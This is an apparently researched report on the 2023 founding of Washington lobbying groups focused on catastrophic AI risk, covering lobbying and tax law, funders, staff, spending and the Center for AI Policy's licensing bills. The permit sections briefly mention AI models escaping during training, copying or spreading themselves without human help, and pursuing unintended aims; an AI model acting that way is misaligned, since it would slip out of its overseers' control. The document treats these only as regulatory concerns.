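# The Founding of Catastrophic-Risk AI Lobbying Groups in Washington, 2023

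## Lobbying rules and AI-risk policy work in Washington before mid-2023

In 2023, people worried about catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence began to set up organisations to lobby the United States Congress. The main ones were the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), launched in June 2023; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which followed late in the year. Until then, the same community had mostly tried to influence Washington indirectly, with its donors funding think tank research and the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Now some of its members registered as lobbyists, wrote bills and asked lawmakers to pass them.

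In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI contributes to mass death, billions of dollars in damage, or a loss of human control over AI systems. AI policy as a whole is broader and also covers bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Because that boundary moves every few months, a law about frontier AI needs a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Licensing means requiring companies to get a government permit before they train, hold or deploy certain systems. Model legislation is complete bill text that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt or borrow from. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the text has no legislative effect unless a member takes it up.

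### What counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 determines who must register and what they must report. It covers any organisation that lobbies, whatever its tax category, but does not limit how much lobbying it may do. The tax code sets those limits for nonprofits. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018), AFJ's guide for nonprofits, explains that registering has no effect on a group's tax exemption.

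The Act's key term is "lobbying contact", which the statutory text in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* defines as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation (including proposals), a regulation, a government programme or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. An organisation with its own lobbyists is its own client. Covered officials include every member of Congress and their staff, the President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior or political appointees elsewhere in the executive branch.

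Because of the Act's exceptions, a lot of policy work never appears in lobbying records. Public speeches, articles and reports are not lobbying contacts, and neither is testimony to a congressional committee or a written answer to an official who asked for specific information. A think-tank researcher can therefore publish a paper calling for a new law, repeat the call at a hearing, and email a Senate aide the figures she requested, all without making a lobbying contact. If he then calls the aide unprompted to argue for the bill, that is a contact. Similarly, posting model legislation on a website is publication, but emailing it to a congressional office and asking for a sponsor looks like lobbying.

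To count as a lobbyist, a person must work for pay, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying activities over some three-month period. Those activities include planning, preparation and background research that was intended, when it was done, for use in contacts, as well as the contacts themselves.

The employer of such a person must register within 45 days, unless its lobbying costs stay below a threshold. Inside Political Law's *LDA’s Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000* (2021) gives the thresholds that applied in 2023: $14,000 a quarter for an organisation with in-house lobbyists, and $3,000 a quarter in income from a client for an outside lobbying firm. Both are low, and a single full-time lobbyist's Washington salary would easily exceed the first.

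Registered organisations then file a report every quarter. According to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, the report must contain:

- the general issue areas, by code, and the specific issues, with bill numbers where a bill exists;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted;
- the names of the lobbyists who were active in each area;
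- a good-faith estimate of total lobbying expenses, to the nearest $10,000 once they reach $5,000.

The filings omit much that a historian of these groups would want. A filer must report that it lobbied the Senate but not which senators, and it gives total spending without dividing it by issue. Funders also mostly go unnamed, because a registrant must list an outside organisation only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. The guidance treats merely donating as passive.

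### What the tax code allows

Most think tanks and charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, which can offer donors a tax deduction. As a condition of that benefit, they may take no part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Chung, 2025). Courts have never fixed a number for "substantial", but in cases where they found the lobbying insubstantial, it made up 5 to 20 per cent of spending.

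A charity that wants more certainty can choose a formula instead. Under the formula, set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it can spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. If it spends more, it owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and a charity that persistently exceeds the limit by more than half loses its tax exemption. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities had chosen the formula.

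Private foundations, which draw their money from a limited number of sources, face a stricter rule. They generally owe a 20 per cent tax on any lobbying expenditure. Nonpartisan analysis and research can fall outside the tax definition of lobbying, so a donor who gives through a private foundation has a tax reason to pay for studies rather than lobbyists, whichever the donor thinks does more good.

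A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare", organisation may lobby without limit, and lobbying can be its only activity if it serves the organisation's purpose. It may also do some campaign work, as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. The public usually cannot see who the large donors are in either category.

A group can combine the advantages by running one organisation of each kind. The Supreme Court described this arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), when it upheld the limit on lobbying by charities. The Court reasoned that Congress had declined to subsidise charities' lobbying but had not silenced anyone, and that a lobbying group could still put its other work into a separate 501(c)(3). The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund use this arrangement.

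### Think-tank grants and the Horizon fellowship

Most of the money behind the earlier approach came from Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of work on AI risk in this period. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of its funds. Its first big grant in Washington went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced CSET's launch under Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The grant was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Georgetown University*.

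CSET received more funding in 2021. It put the increase at $42 million, which brought its total for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. But *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $38.92 million in August 2021. It also mentions support from January of that year, which may account for the difference.

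Matheny went on to the Biden White House and then to the RAND Corporation, one of the oldest American think tanks, as its president. Open Philanthropy's money followed him there. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation from October 2023, reported a further $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. That is the source of the figure of "more than $15 million" that critics and RAND itself then argued over. It understates the year, because Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. The three sums come to about $26 million. (An undated notice from Open Philanthropy puts a biosecurity gift to RAND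 at $14 million. If this is the May gift, the total is higher still.)

Fellowships were the other part of the approach, and they cost far less. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first cohort of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon, a nonprofit that pays people with technical backgrounds to work temporarily in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover such salaries. Older programmes, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowships, had also placed fellows in Congress.

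By October 2023 more than a dozen Horizon fellows held posts in Congress, in agencies including the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing his own licensing plan. Open Philanthropy said in its description of the programme that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members of Congress on technology.

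Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Ethics specialists still saw a conflict of interest in the fellowship. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, such a fellow seems to count as an official who can be lobbied, because the Act's list of covered officials includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member of Congress, whoever pays the salary. A fellow who briefs her senator on an AI bill is doing staff work, which is not disclosed in quarterly lobbying reports.

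### The RAND licensing proposal

Formally, the funder paid for expertise, and elected officials decided what to do with it. But an email from the spring of 2023 shows that advice had already become hard to distinguish from advocacy.

On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked with Matheny in the White House, wrote to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. According to Politico, the proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. Alstott said he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott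 wanted discretion because the text was not yet final. RAND denied that Open Philanthropy's gifts had influenced its recommendations.

Politico's account does not give enough detail to establish whether this was lobbying in the legal sense. The Act covers communications such as a legislative proposal sent to congressional staff, but only if they are made on behalf of a client or employer, and the phrase "not a RAND report" suggests that this one was not. A written reply to a staffer's request for specific information would be exempt. Even repeated contacts would not make Alstott a lobbyist unless such work took up a fifth of his time. Politico did not accuse him or RAND of breaking the rules. Still, he was a specialist taking a specific regulatory proposal to dozens of offices in both parties, which is much of what a lobbyist does. There was, however, no public text, no organisation willing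 to put its name to the proposal, and no disclosure report.

Colleagues made the same case in forms that the Act clearly exempts. Matheny recommended licensing in testimony to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, also publicly supported licensing. Licensing, the central idea in CAIP's first model bill, was therefore circulating on Capitol Hill before CAIP existed.

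### Why spring 2023 looked like an opening

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months members of Congress who had given little thought to machine learning were using it or hearing about it from constituents. Two events in May 2023 brought talk of AI catastrophe into the mainstream. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing for the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many leading researchers.

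This put advocates of regulation in an unusual position. Altman, who ran the best-known company in the field, had asked for the kind of rule they wanted, and his competitors had publicly endorsed the reason for it. But the agreement was limited. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", and critics suspected that Altman's proposal would mainly protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Senators were still interested, and by September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had included licensing in a bipartisan framework.

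Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a sharp critic of the focus on extinction, told Politico that Congress has little patience for technology issues and that many people expected only "one shot" before lawmakers moved on. He was arguing that Congress should use that chance to address present-day harms. People worried about catastrophe could use the same reasoning to argue for addressing catastrophic risk first, and reports and fellowships would not have seemed the best approach to them if time was short.

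Other organisations with a stake in AI also lobbied more after the release of ChatGPT. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* searched federal disclosures and counted 1,552 lobbyist engagements on AI-related issues in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023, a rise of 120 per cent. Each engagement pairs one lobbyist with one client, so a person who worked for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. The number of individual lobbyists in 2023 was 2,136. The number of clients rose from 272 to 566. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that the research group OpenSecrets counted fewer organisations in 2023, 460, but a steeper rise of more than 190 per cent. Public Citizen's search also included topics such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

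Very little of this lobbying concerned catastrophic risk. According to Public Citizen, 85 per cent of the 2023 engagements were for corporations or corporate-aligned trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had 81 lobbyists on AI issues, and Microsoft had 60. Among the 50 clients with the most lobbyists, only five did not represent corporate interests: two hospitals, the AFL-CIO union federation, the older people's group AARP and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

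## Who founded the groups, with what money and legal form

The groups worried about catastrophe started with a handful of people, fewer than the corporate lobbying teams had. CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund first appeared in the lobbying records in 2023, and ARI followed in March 2024. Of the 451 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, 334 had not done so before, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in TIME that a forum user, Espiritdescali, reposted. All three groups chose the 501(c)(4) form, which left them free to lobby. They differed much more in who ran them and in how willing they were to use the word "extinction" with congressional aides.

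### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers. Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its executive director, wrote in a 2025 appeal for donations that none of them had any political experience. CAIP's launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum lists three team members: Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity.

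Larsen had done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI since the 2000s, according to *Thomas Larsen*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. After Harvard Law School, Green-Lowe worked as a lawyer at small firms that represented clients such as injured workers and evicted tenants. He later helped homeless shelters comply with federal rules. He had some experience in data science, and by 2025 he had counted himself an effective altruist for 15 years. Kraus had a data science degree from the University of Michigan and had helped develop an introductory course on AI safety. He had also done research for the Center for AI Safety, whose own lobbying arm started a month after CAIP.

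CAIP's founders wanted to break with the think-tank approach. They wrote in the announcement that many organisations were developing ideas and gathering influence for later use, but CAIP would turn ideas into legislative text and lobby for it "now", while political interest was high. They already had a proposal for a federal authority that would license advanced AI and could shut down frontier development in an emergency. They called this giving the government a "stop button for AI". They thought preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe AI development for several years. Powers on that scale would have been hard to justify to an aide who thought the concern was biased software, and the founders said they were being "explicit about extinction risk with policy makers".

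In October 2023, Larsen (2023) put CAIP's case in a written comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President. He saw a "significant chance that in the next 3–10 years" AI systems would pose significant threats to national security. He argued mainly from the growth of inputs, writing that the computing power used to train advanced systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year, that large training runs cost $100 million, and that some projects were planning $1 billion runs for 2024. He added that AI was already automating parts of AI research, and that some economic models forecast huge leaps in capability within months at some point in the next decade.

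Larsen admitted that past forecasts had erred in both directions, and claimed only that nobody should be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. This claim is modest compared with the policy he based on it, which included an international agreement to prevent such systems until adequate safety techniques existed. His argument for the policy depends on how bad the outcome would be if the systems arrived early, but the word "extinction" does not appear in the comment, despite the promise of candour in the announcement. Larsen wrote about misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend) and weapons of mass destruction, presenting both as national security risks.

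CAIP's own lobbying registration took effect on 20 November 2023. Green-Lowe and Kraus also registered individually, with CAIP as their client and with earlier effective dates of 14 July for Green-Lowe and 1 August for Kraus. The effective date is when the lobbying work began, and the form can be filed later. The registration numbers suggest that both men filed after CAIP did. This would fit with Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (February 2024), which dates the first registrations of both CAIP and the Center for AI Safety to late 2023. CAIP's lobbying had probably started in the summer.

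The summer dates are a little puzzling because the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers only paid lobbyists, and Green-Lowe remembered the first team as volunteers who made their first professional hires in winter. The two men may have been drawing some pay by summer, or they may have registered out of caution. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists Kraus's stated purpose as supporting legislation that "mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". Nearly all of CAIP's later filings use the same phrase.

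The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its first money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a programme backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its launch announcement, CAIP described itself as "funding constrained" and warned applicants that it did not know how many people it could hire. In late 2024 it used Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, to seek donations for its 2025 work. It described its main funders as mid-level and major donors concerned about AI risks, and mentioned a recent grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another channel for Tallinn's giving. With 11 days left, the appeal was $20,000 short of its minimum goal. One commenter, Michael Dickens, said he was a fan of CAIP because it was one of the few AI policy groups with an explicit focus on existential risk and a concrete plan. Neither the announcement nor the appeal mentions Open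 Philanthropy as a funder. CAIP ran short of money in May 2025.

According to Green-Lowe, much of CAIP's founding team left for other projects shortly after the first professional hires. Larsen later joined the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. Kraus stayed and ran the newsletter and podcast. Green-Lowe took over as executive director while he was still drafting CAIP's model legislation and reviewing other people's bills. Until October 2024 he also wrote all the funding applications. CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. He estimated that about six people did the work on average.

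Green-Lowe thought that the people with a record of supporting AI safety, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, were among the least likely to know how to operate on Capitol Hill. He therefore recruited some of them and some experienced Washington advocates, and had each group teach the other. Three of the recruits handled relations with Congress:

- Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and had worked for the House Transportation Committee.
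- Kate Forscey had been senior technology adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley.
- Mark Reddish came from a trade association for first responders and emergency call systems.

Green-Lowe credited all three with at least a decade of work on Capitol Hill, but most of the posts he listed for Reddish were elsewhere. The communications team included Marc Ross, who had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. On the policy side, Joe Kwon helped decide which systems the model legislation should cover. He had spent four years on research that included the inner workings of neural networks. Claudia Wilson, a former consultant, estimated what compliance would cost companies.

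### The CAIS Action Fund

The CAIS Action Fund grew out of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded in 2022. Longterm Wiki's online database entry, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, lists him as the Action Fund's founder by way of the parent organisation and gives him no separate title at the fund. The Center for AI Safety's year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), describes advocacy as one of the organisation's three kinds of work, alongside research and bringing new people into the field. The argument for combining them was that neither research nor regulation would be enough alone, and that both had to happen quickly because nobody knew how fast AI would progress.

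Because the Center for AI Safety was a 501(c)(3), it needed a separate legal body for large-scale advocacy. Cause IQ, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax data, dates that body, the Action Fund, to July 2023, two months after the Center published its statement on extinction. In 2023 the Action Fund had two employees, took in $718,870 and spent $139,139, and was still working to obtain 501(c)(4) status. Its lobbying registration took effect on 11 September.

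Politico's February article put the group's lobbying at close to $100,000 for the last quarter of 2023. If so, roughly 70 per cent of the Action Fund's spending that year went on lobbying. (The figure is approximate, since the tax code and the Lobbying Disclosure Act define lobbying differently.)

Siviq, another site that uses tax returns, lists the Action Fund's 2024 revenue as $3,577,153 and its expenses as $2,394,762, about 17 times what it spent in its first, partial year. If at least half of those expenses went to lobbying, the total exceeded $1 million, the most a charity may spend on lobbying in a year under the tax formula. The best-paid officer received about $293,000, or 8.2 per cent of revenue.

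The funders are harder to identify. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* records $1 million from Tallinn in 2024, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This would be more than a quarter of the year's revenue. But the supporting record in the same entry names the parent charity as the recipient, so the money may not have gone to the Action Fund. Politico mentioned Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants as funders of the two lobbying groups taken together. CAIP acknowledged Lightspeed but did not mention Open Philanthropy, whose money presumably went to the Center for AI Safety or its Action Fund.

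Varun Krovi, the executive director, had policy experience that CAIP's founders lacked. CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* credits him with more than 15 years in policy and advocacy, including a post as a chief of staff on Capitol Hill. He had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and on the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel by early 2024. The group held launch events in Washington in July 2024, a year after it was formed.

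The parent organisation had published the best-known sentence about extinction in the AI debate, but the Action Fund now describes its work in milder terms. On its website, the CAIS Action Fund says it promotes policies to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI and protect against AI-related national security threats". The summary of its purpose in Cause IQ refers to "societal-scale risks". The group may have spoken more bluntly at first, since Politico described both its message and CAIP's as a warning about extinction. Calvin was more restrained, telling Politico that the risks of AI remained neglected and that the technology was in danger of outpacing the work on them.

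### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023 and launched it publicly on 6 March 2024. Carson, a Democrat, had been a member of Congress, Under Secretary of the Army and acting Under Secretary of Defense, and has also been president of the University of Tulsa. Gastfriend had run DynamiCare Health, a digital health start-up, according to ARI's *Team* page. Carson told Axios, for *New approach to regulating AI*, that he had realised at the Army that AI would transform warfare, and that because of ChatGPT he then decided to assemble a bipartisan team from outside Silicon Valley to advise the government on AI's civilian effects.

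The advisory board included Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Diane Rinaldo, a former acting head of the federal agency that advises the President on telecommunications. Axios identified Gastfriend as an effective altruist. Carson said the Republicans and libertarians on ARI's board would help show support from across the political spectrum.

ARI has consistently said that it takes no money from industry, but its description of its donors has changed. At the launch, Carson and Gastfriend (2024), in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, wrote that individuals who shared their concerns funded the group. Axios reported that the seed money came from the two founders themselves. A later list, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, still includes both founders, along with Steve Newman, a software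 entrepreneur. But it also names three organisations:

- Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy;
- the Omidyar Network, some of whose staff had received the RAND licensing proposal in April 2023;
- Inclusive Abundance Action, an advocacy group.

ARI also says that it refuses money from outside the United States and is independent of its donors. The list gives no dates or amounts, so it does not indicate how soon institutional money arrived or how much of the budget it covers. It does show that Open Philanthropy, which was missing from CAIP's account of its own donors, came to support ARI.

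ARI's lobbying registration took effect on 11 March 2024, five days after the launch. Its third-quarter report, in the records of the U.S. Senate (2024), lists two lobbyists. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. Satya Thallam had been a senior counsellor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. ARI also hired outside lobbyists that year. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Manchin, and Lisa Kountoupes, who had handled a president's relations with the House of Representatives.

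Another outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, represented ARI from 19 November 2025, according to Hale's *Lobbying Registration* (2026). Its two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, had both been counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell and to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. The careers of the people ARI had hired make it hard to believe that it was relying on technical expertise rather than "revolving-door access", as Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying disclosures, suggested in 2026.

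ARI went further than the other two in preparing for electoral politics by setting up a political action committee, the legal entity through which American groups give money to candidates. ProPublica's *Americans For Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (Ari Pac)* lists a founding statement in the 2024 election cycle, with Gastfriend as treasurer, but no regular financial reports.

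In their launch statement, Carson and Gastfriend listed current harms such as algorithmic bias, then national security, and then "emerging risks", meaning threats that had only begun to appear and might develop unpredictably. They did not mention extinction. Catastrophic risk could fit under national security or emerging risks, but a reader who did not know the founders might have taken ARI for a general technology policy group.

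### Reported lobbying spending

CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund each reported close to $100,000 of lobbying for the last quarter of 2023. Legis1 puts CAIP's total from then until the end of March 2025 at $483,720, including $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025. Another Legis1 article reports a further $74,165 for the second quarter, which would bring the total to about $558,000, but the same article gives a total of $531,720 "since 2024". The first article attributes that same $531,720 to Forscey's filings alone, which is more than the total it gives for all of CAIP. The site evidently added up the filings in different ways, so CAIP's total can only be put at about half a million dollars.

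ARI spent much more than CAIP. It reported spending $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024, nearly half of what CAIP had spent by March 2025. Legis1 puts ARI's total at $2.81 million by early 2026, about five times CAIP's. That averages more than $300,000 a quarter, though the total may count some money twice, because the spending ARI reports can include fees that its outside firms also report as income.

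| | CAIP | CAIS Action Fund | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2023 | July 2023 | Late 2023; public launch 6 March 2024 |
| Founders | Four volunteers; the early team included Larsen, Green-Lowe and Kraus | Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks | Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend |
| Legal form | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(4) with a 501(c)(3) parent | 501(c)(4) with a political action committee |
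| Known funders | Lightspeed Grants and private donors; later the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Possibly the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1 million, 2024) | The founders; later also Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Steve Newman |
| Effective date of own lobbying registration | 20 November 2023 | 11 September 2023 | 11 March 2024 |
| Staff with government experience | Waldrip, Forscey | Krovi | Carson, Calidas, Thallam |
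| Reported lobbying | Close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023; $483,720 by March 2025 | Close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023 | $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024; $2.81 million by early 2026 |
| Public description of the danger | Extinction, by name | National security threats | Current harms, national security and emerging risks |

Several other groups also worked on these issues. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, had its own US policy team. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) proposed ways to turn the Senate's AI roadmap into legislation. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, co-sponsored California's AI safety bill SB 1047 with the CAIS Action Fund. It later registered to lobby Congress itself and reported $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate,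 2025). PauseAI US organised volunteers to demand a halt to frontier AI development. In Green-Lowe's experience, making that request to congressional staff brought "blank stares" and a quick end to meetings.

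## The licensing proposal of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP wanted Congress to license the riskiest AI systems rather than halt AI development, and it wrote two versions of a licensing bill. Under the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the 2024 draft), panels of federal officials would have decided on permits for each stage of a system's development. The Responsible AI Act of 2025 (the 2025 draft) would have given most of the inspection to private auditors and a veto to a small federal office.

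### Deciding which systems need a licence

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) first argued for licensing at length in October 2023, in response to a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that proposed licences for models on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) starts from the difficulty of predicting what a new model can do. CAIP argued that if leading companies could not forecast when dangerous skills would appear, "risk management cannot be optional". It wanted the licensing body to examine a developer's technical safeguards, information security and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to design bioweapons or copy itself without human help.

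A licensing law has to specify which systems it covers. CAIP thought a fixed computing threshold would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. It suggested looking at "effective compute", which adjusts for this. If a new method halves the arithmetic needed for a given result, a training run that uses the method counts double.

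In 2023 the Center for AI Policy introduced itself on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI catastrophe. Even there, its early thresholds drew criticism. A commenter called Bleys objected to a threshold based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Dozens of adapted versions of Llama 2, a model anyone could download from Meta, already scored above 70 per cent, and Bleys thought they were "laughably far from threats". Bleys suggested regulating models that cost more than $10 million to train, or having an agency set the limit each year as a percentage of the best model's performance.

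CAIP replied that it was confident its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, and that it would rethink them or drop the claim if feedback showed otherwise. It also reworded its description to say that only a few labs "and people working with their models" would currently face regulation. That wording could still cover a great many businesses, since so many build products on those labs' models.

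### Tiers and permits in the 2024 draft

The full bill text appeared on 11 March 2024. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)'s *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked it to one part of a 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI, though CAIP did not endorse the whole plan. The public announcement followed on 9 April with a press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Green-Lowe said that private companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully".

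The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed public reading of the bill, *RTFB*, which goes through it clause by clause. He favours regulating frontier AI and liked much of the draft, but criticised many of its provisions.

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To compete for technical staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150 per cent of base salary in many posts.

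The agency would sort AI systems by how dangerous they might be. At first, the line between low and medium concern was 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in the final training run.

| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, under 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, at least 10^24 FLOP and no grounds for a higher tier | Register the training plan in advance and test the system every month |
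| High | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The developer of a medium-concern system would have to register who was training it, where and why, the maximum computing power the training would use, and the system's final scores on benchmarks chosen by the agency. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for final scores before training had started; perhaps CAIP meant forecasts. If the system reached 80 per cent on any of these benchmarks in a monthly test, it would count as high-concern and the developer would have to stop training.

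A high-concern system needed four kinds of permit:

- The hardware permit covered one specific collection of machines. The agency would consider how the owner checked customers' identities and guarded against hacking and physical theft.
- The training permit covered one system with the features declared in the application. The developer had to describe the intended capabilities, explain why they were safe and offer a theory predicting how they would develop. It also needed a plan for halting if the predictions failed, and protection against the model escaping during training.
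- The model weights permit allowed its holder to possess one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so the agency would look at security and at who had access.
- The deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific group of users. The agency would want evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" and a plan for monitoring it and shutting it down. It would also consider whether the system could help to build bioweapons, speed up AI research or spread by itself.

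A substantial change to the hardware, the model or its user base required a new application. The training permit's rule on added features was especially unclear. Mowshowitz used Google's Gemini chatbot to help him interpret the bill. Under its interpretation, even a button for clearing the chat history might count as a new feature, but making the model faster would not. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model's speed has more to do with safety than such a button does.

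The Administrator would write scoring rules for each permit and update them at least yearly. Applicants would also be scored on their plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, and on their "resources, abilities, reputation". The agency could require outside audits, attempts by hired specialists to break into the system, or limits on computing. The bill listed the factors to consider but mostly left open their weights and the passing score.

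Some applicants could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of eligible systems included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. CAIP had promised such a form in 2023 to spare developers whose systems posed no catastrophic risk. The examples describe systems by their purpose, but Mowshowitz thought eligibility should depend on what a system can do. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, gave the example of a model trained only to predict supply and demand, which might need a broad understanding of the world to do it well.

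Ordinary applications would go to a panel of three human officials called "AI Judges", appointed by the Administrator. The agency would select each panel at random, and private technical evaluators would assist the judges. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, although the bill anticipated that the agency might lack the staff to meet this deadline. A rejected developer could appeal to a permanent board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts.

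Mowshowitz thought this gave the wrong side the benefit of the doubt. Criminal courts allow appeals because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. If approving a dangerous system is the worse mistake here, a company should not get several chances to overturn a refusal. Robins thought the structure favoured refusal, partly because a second official inside the agency could challenge a head who was not cautious enough.

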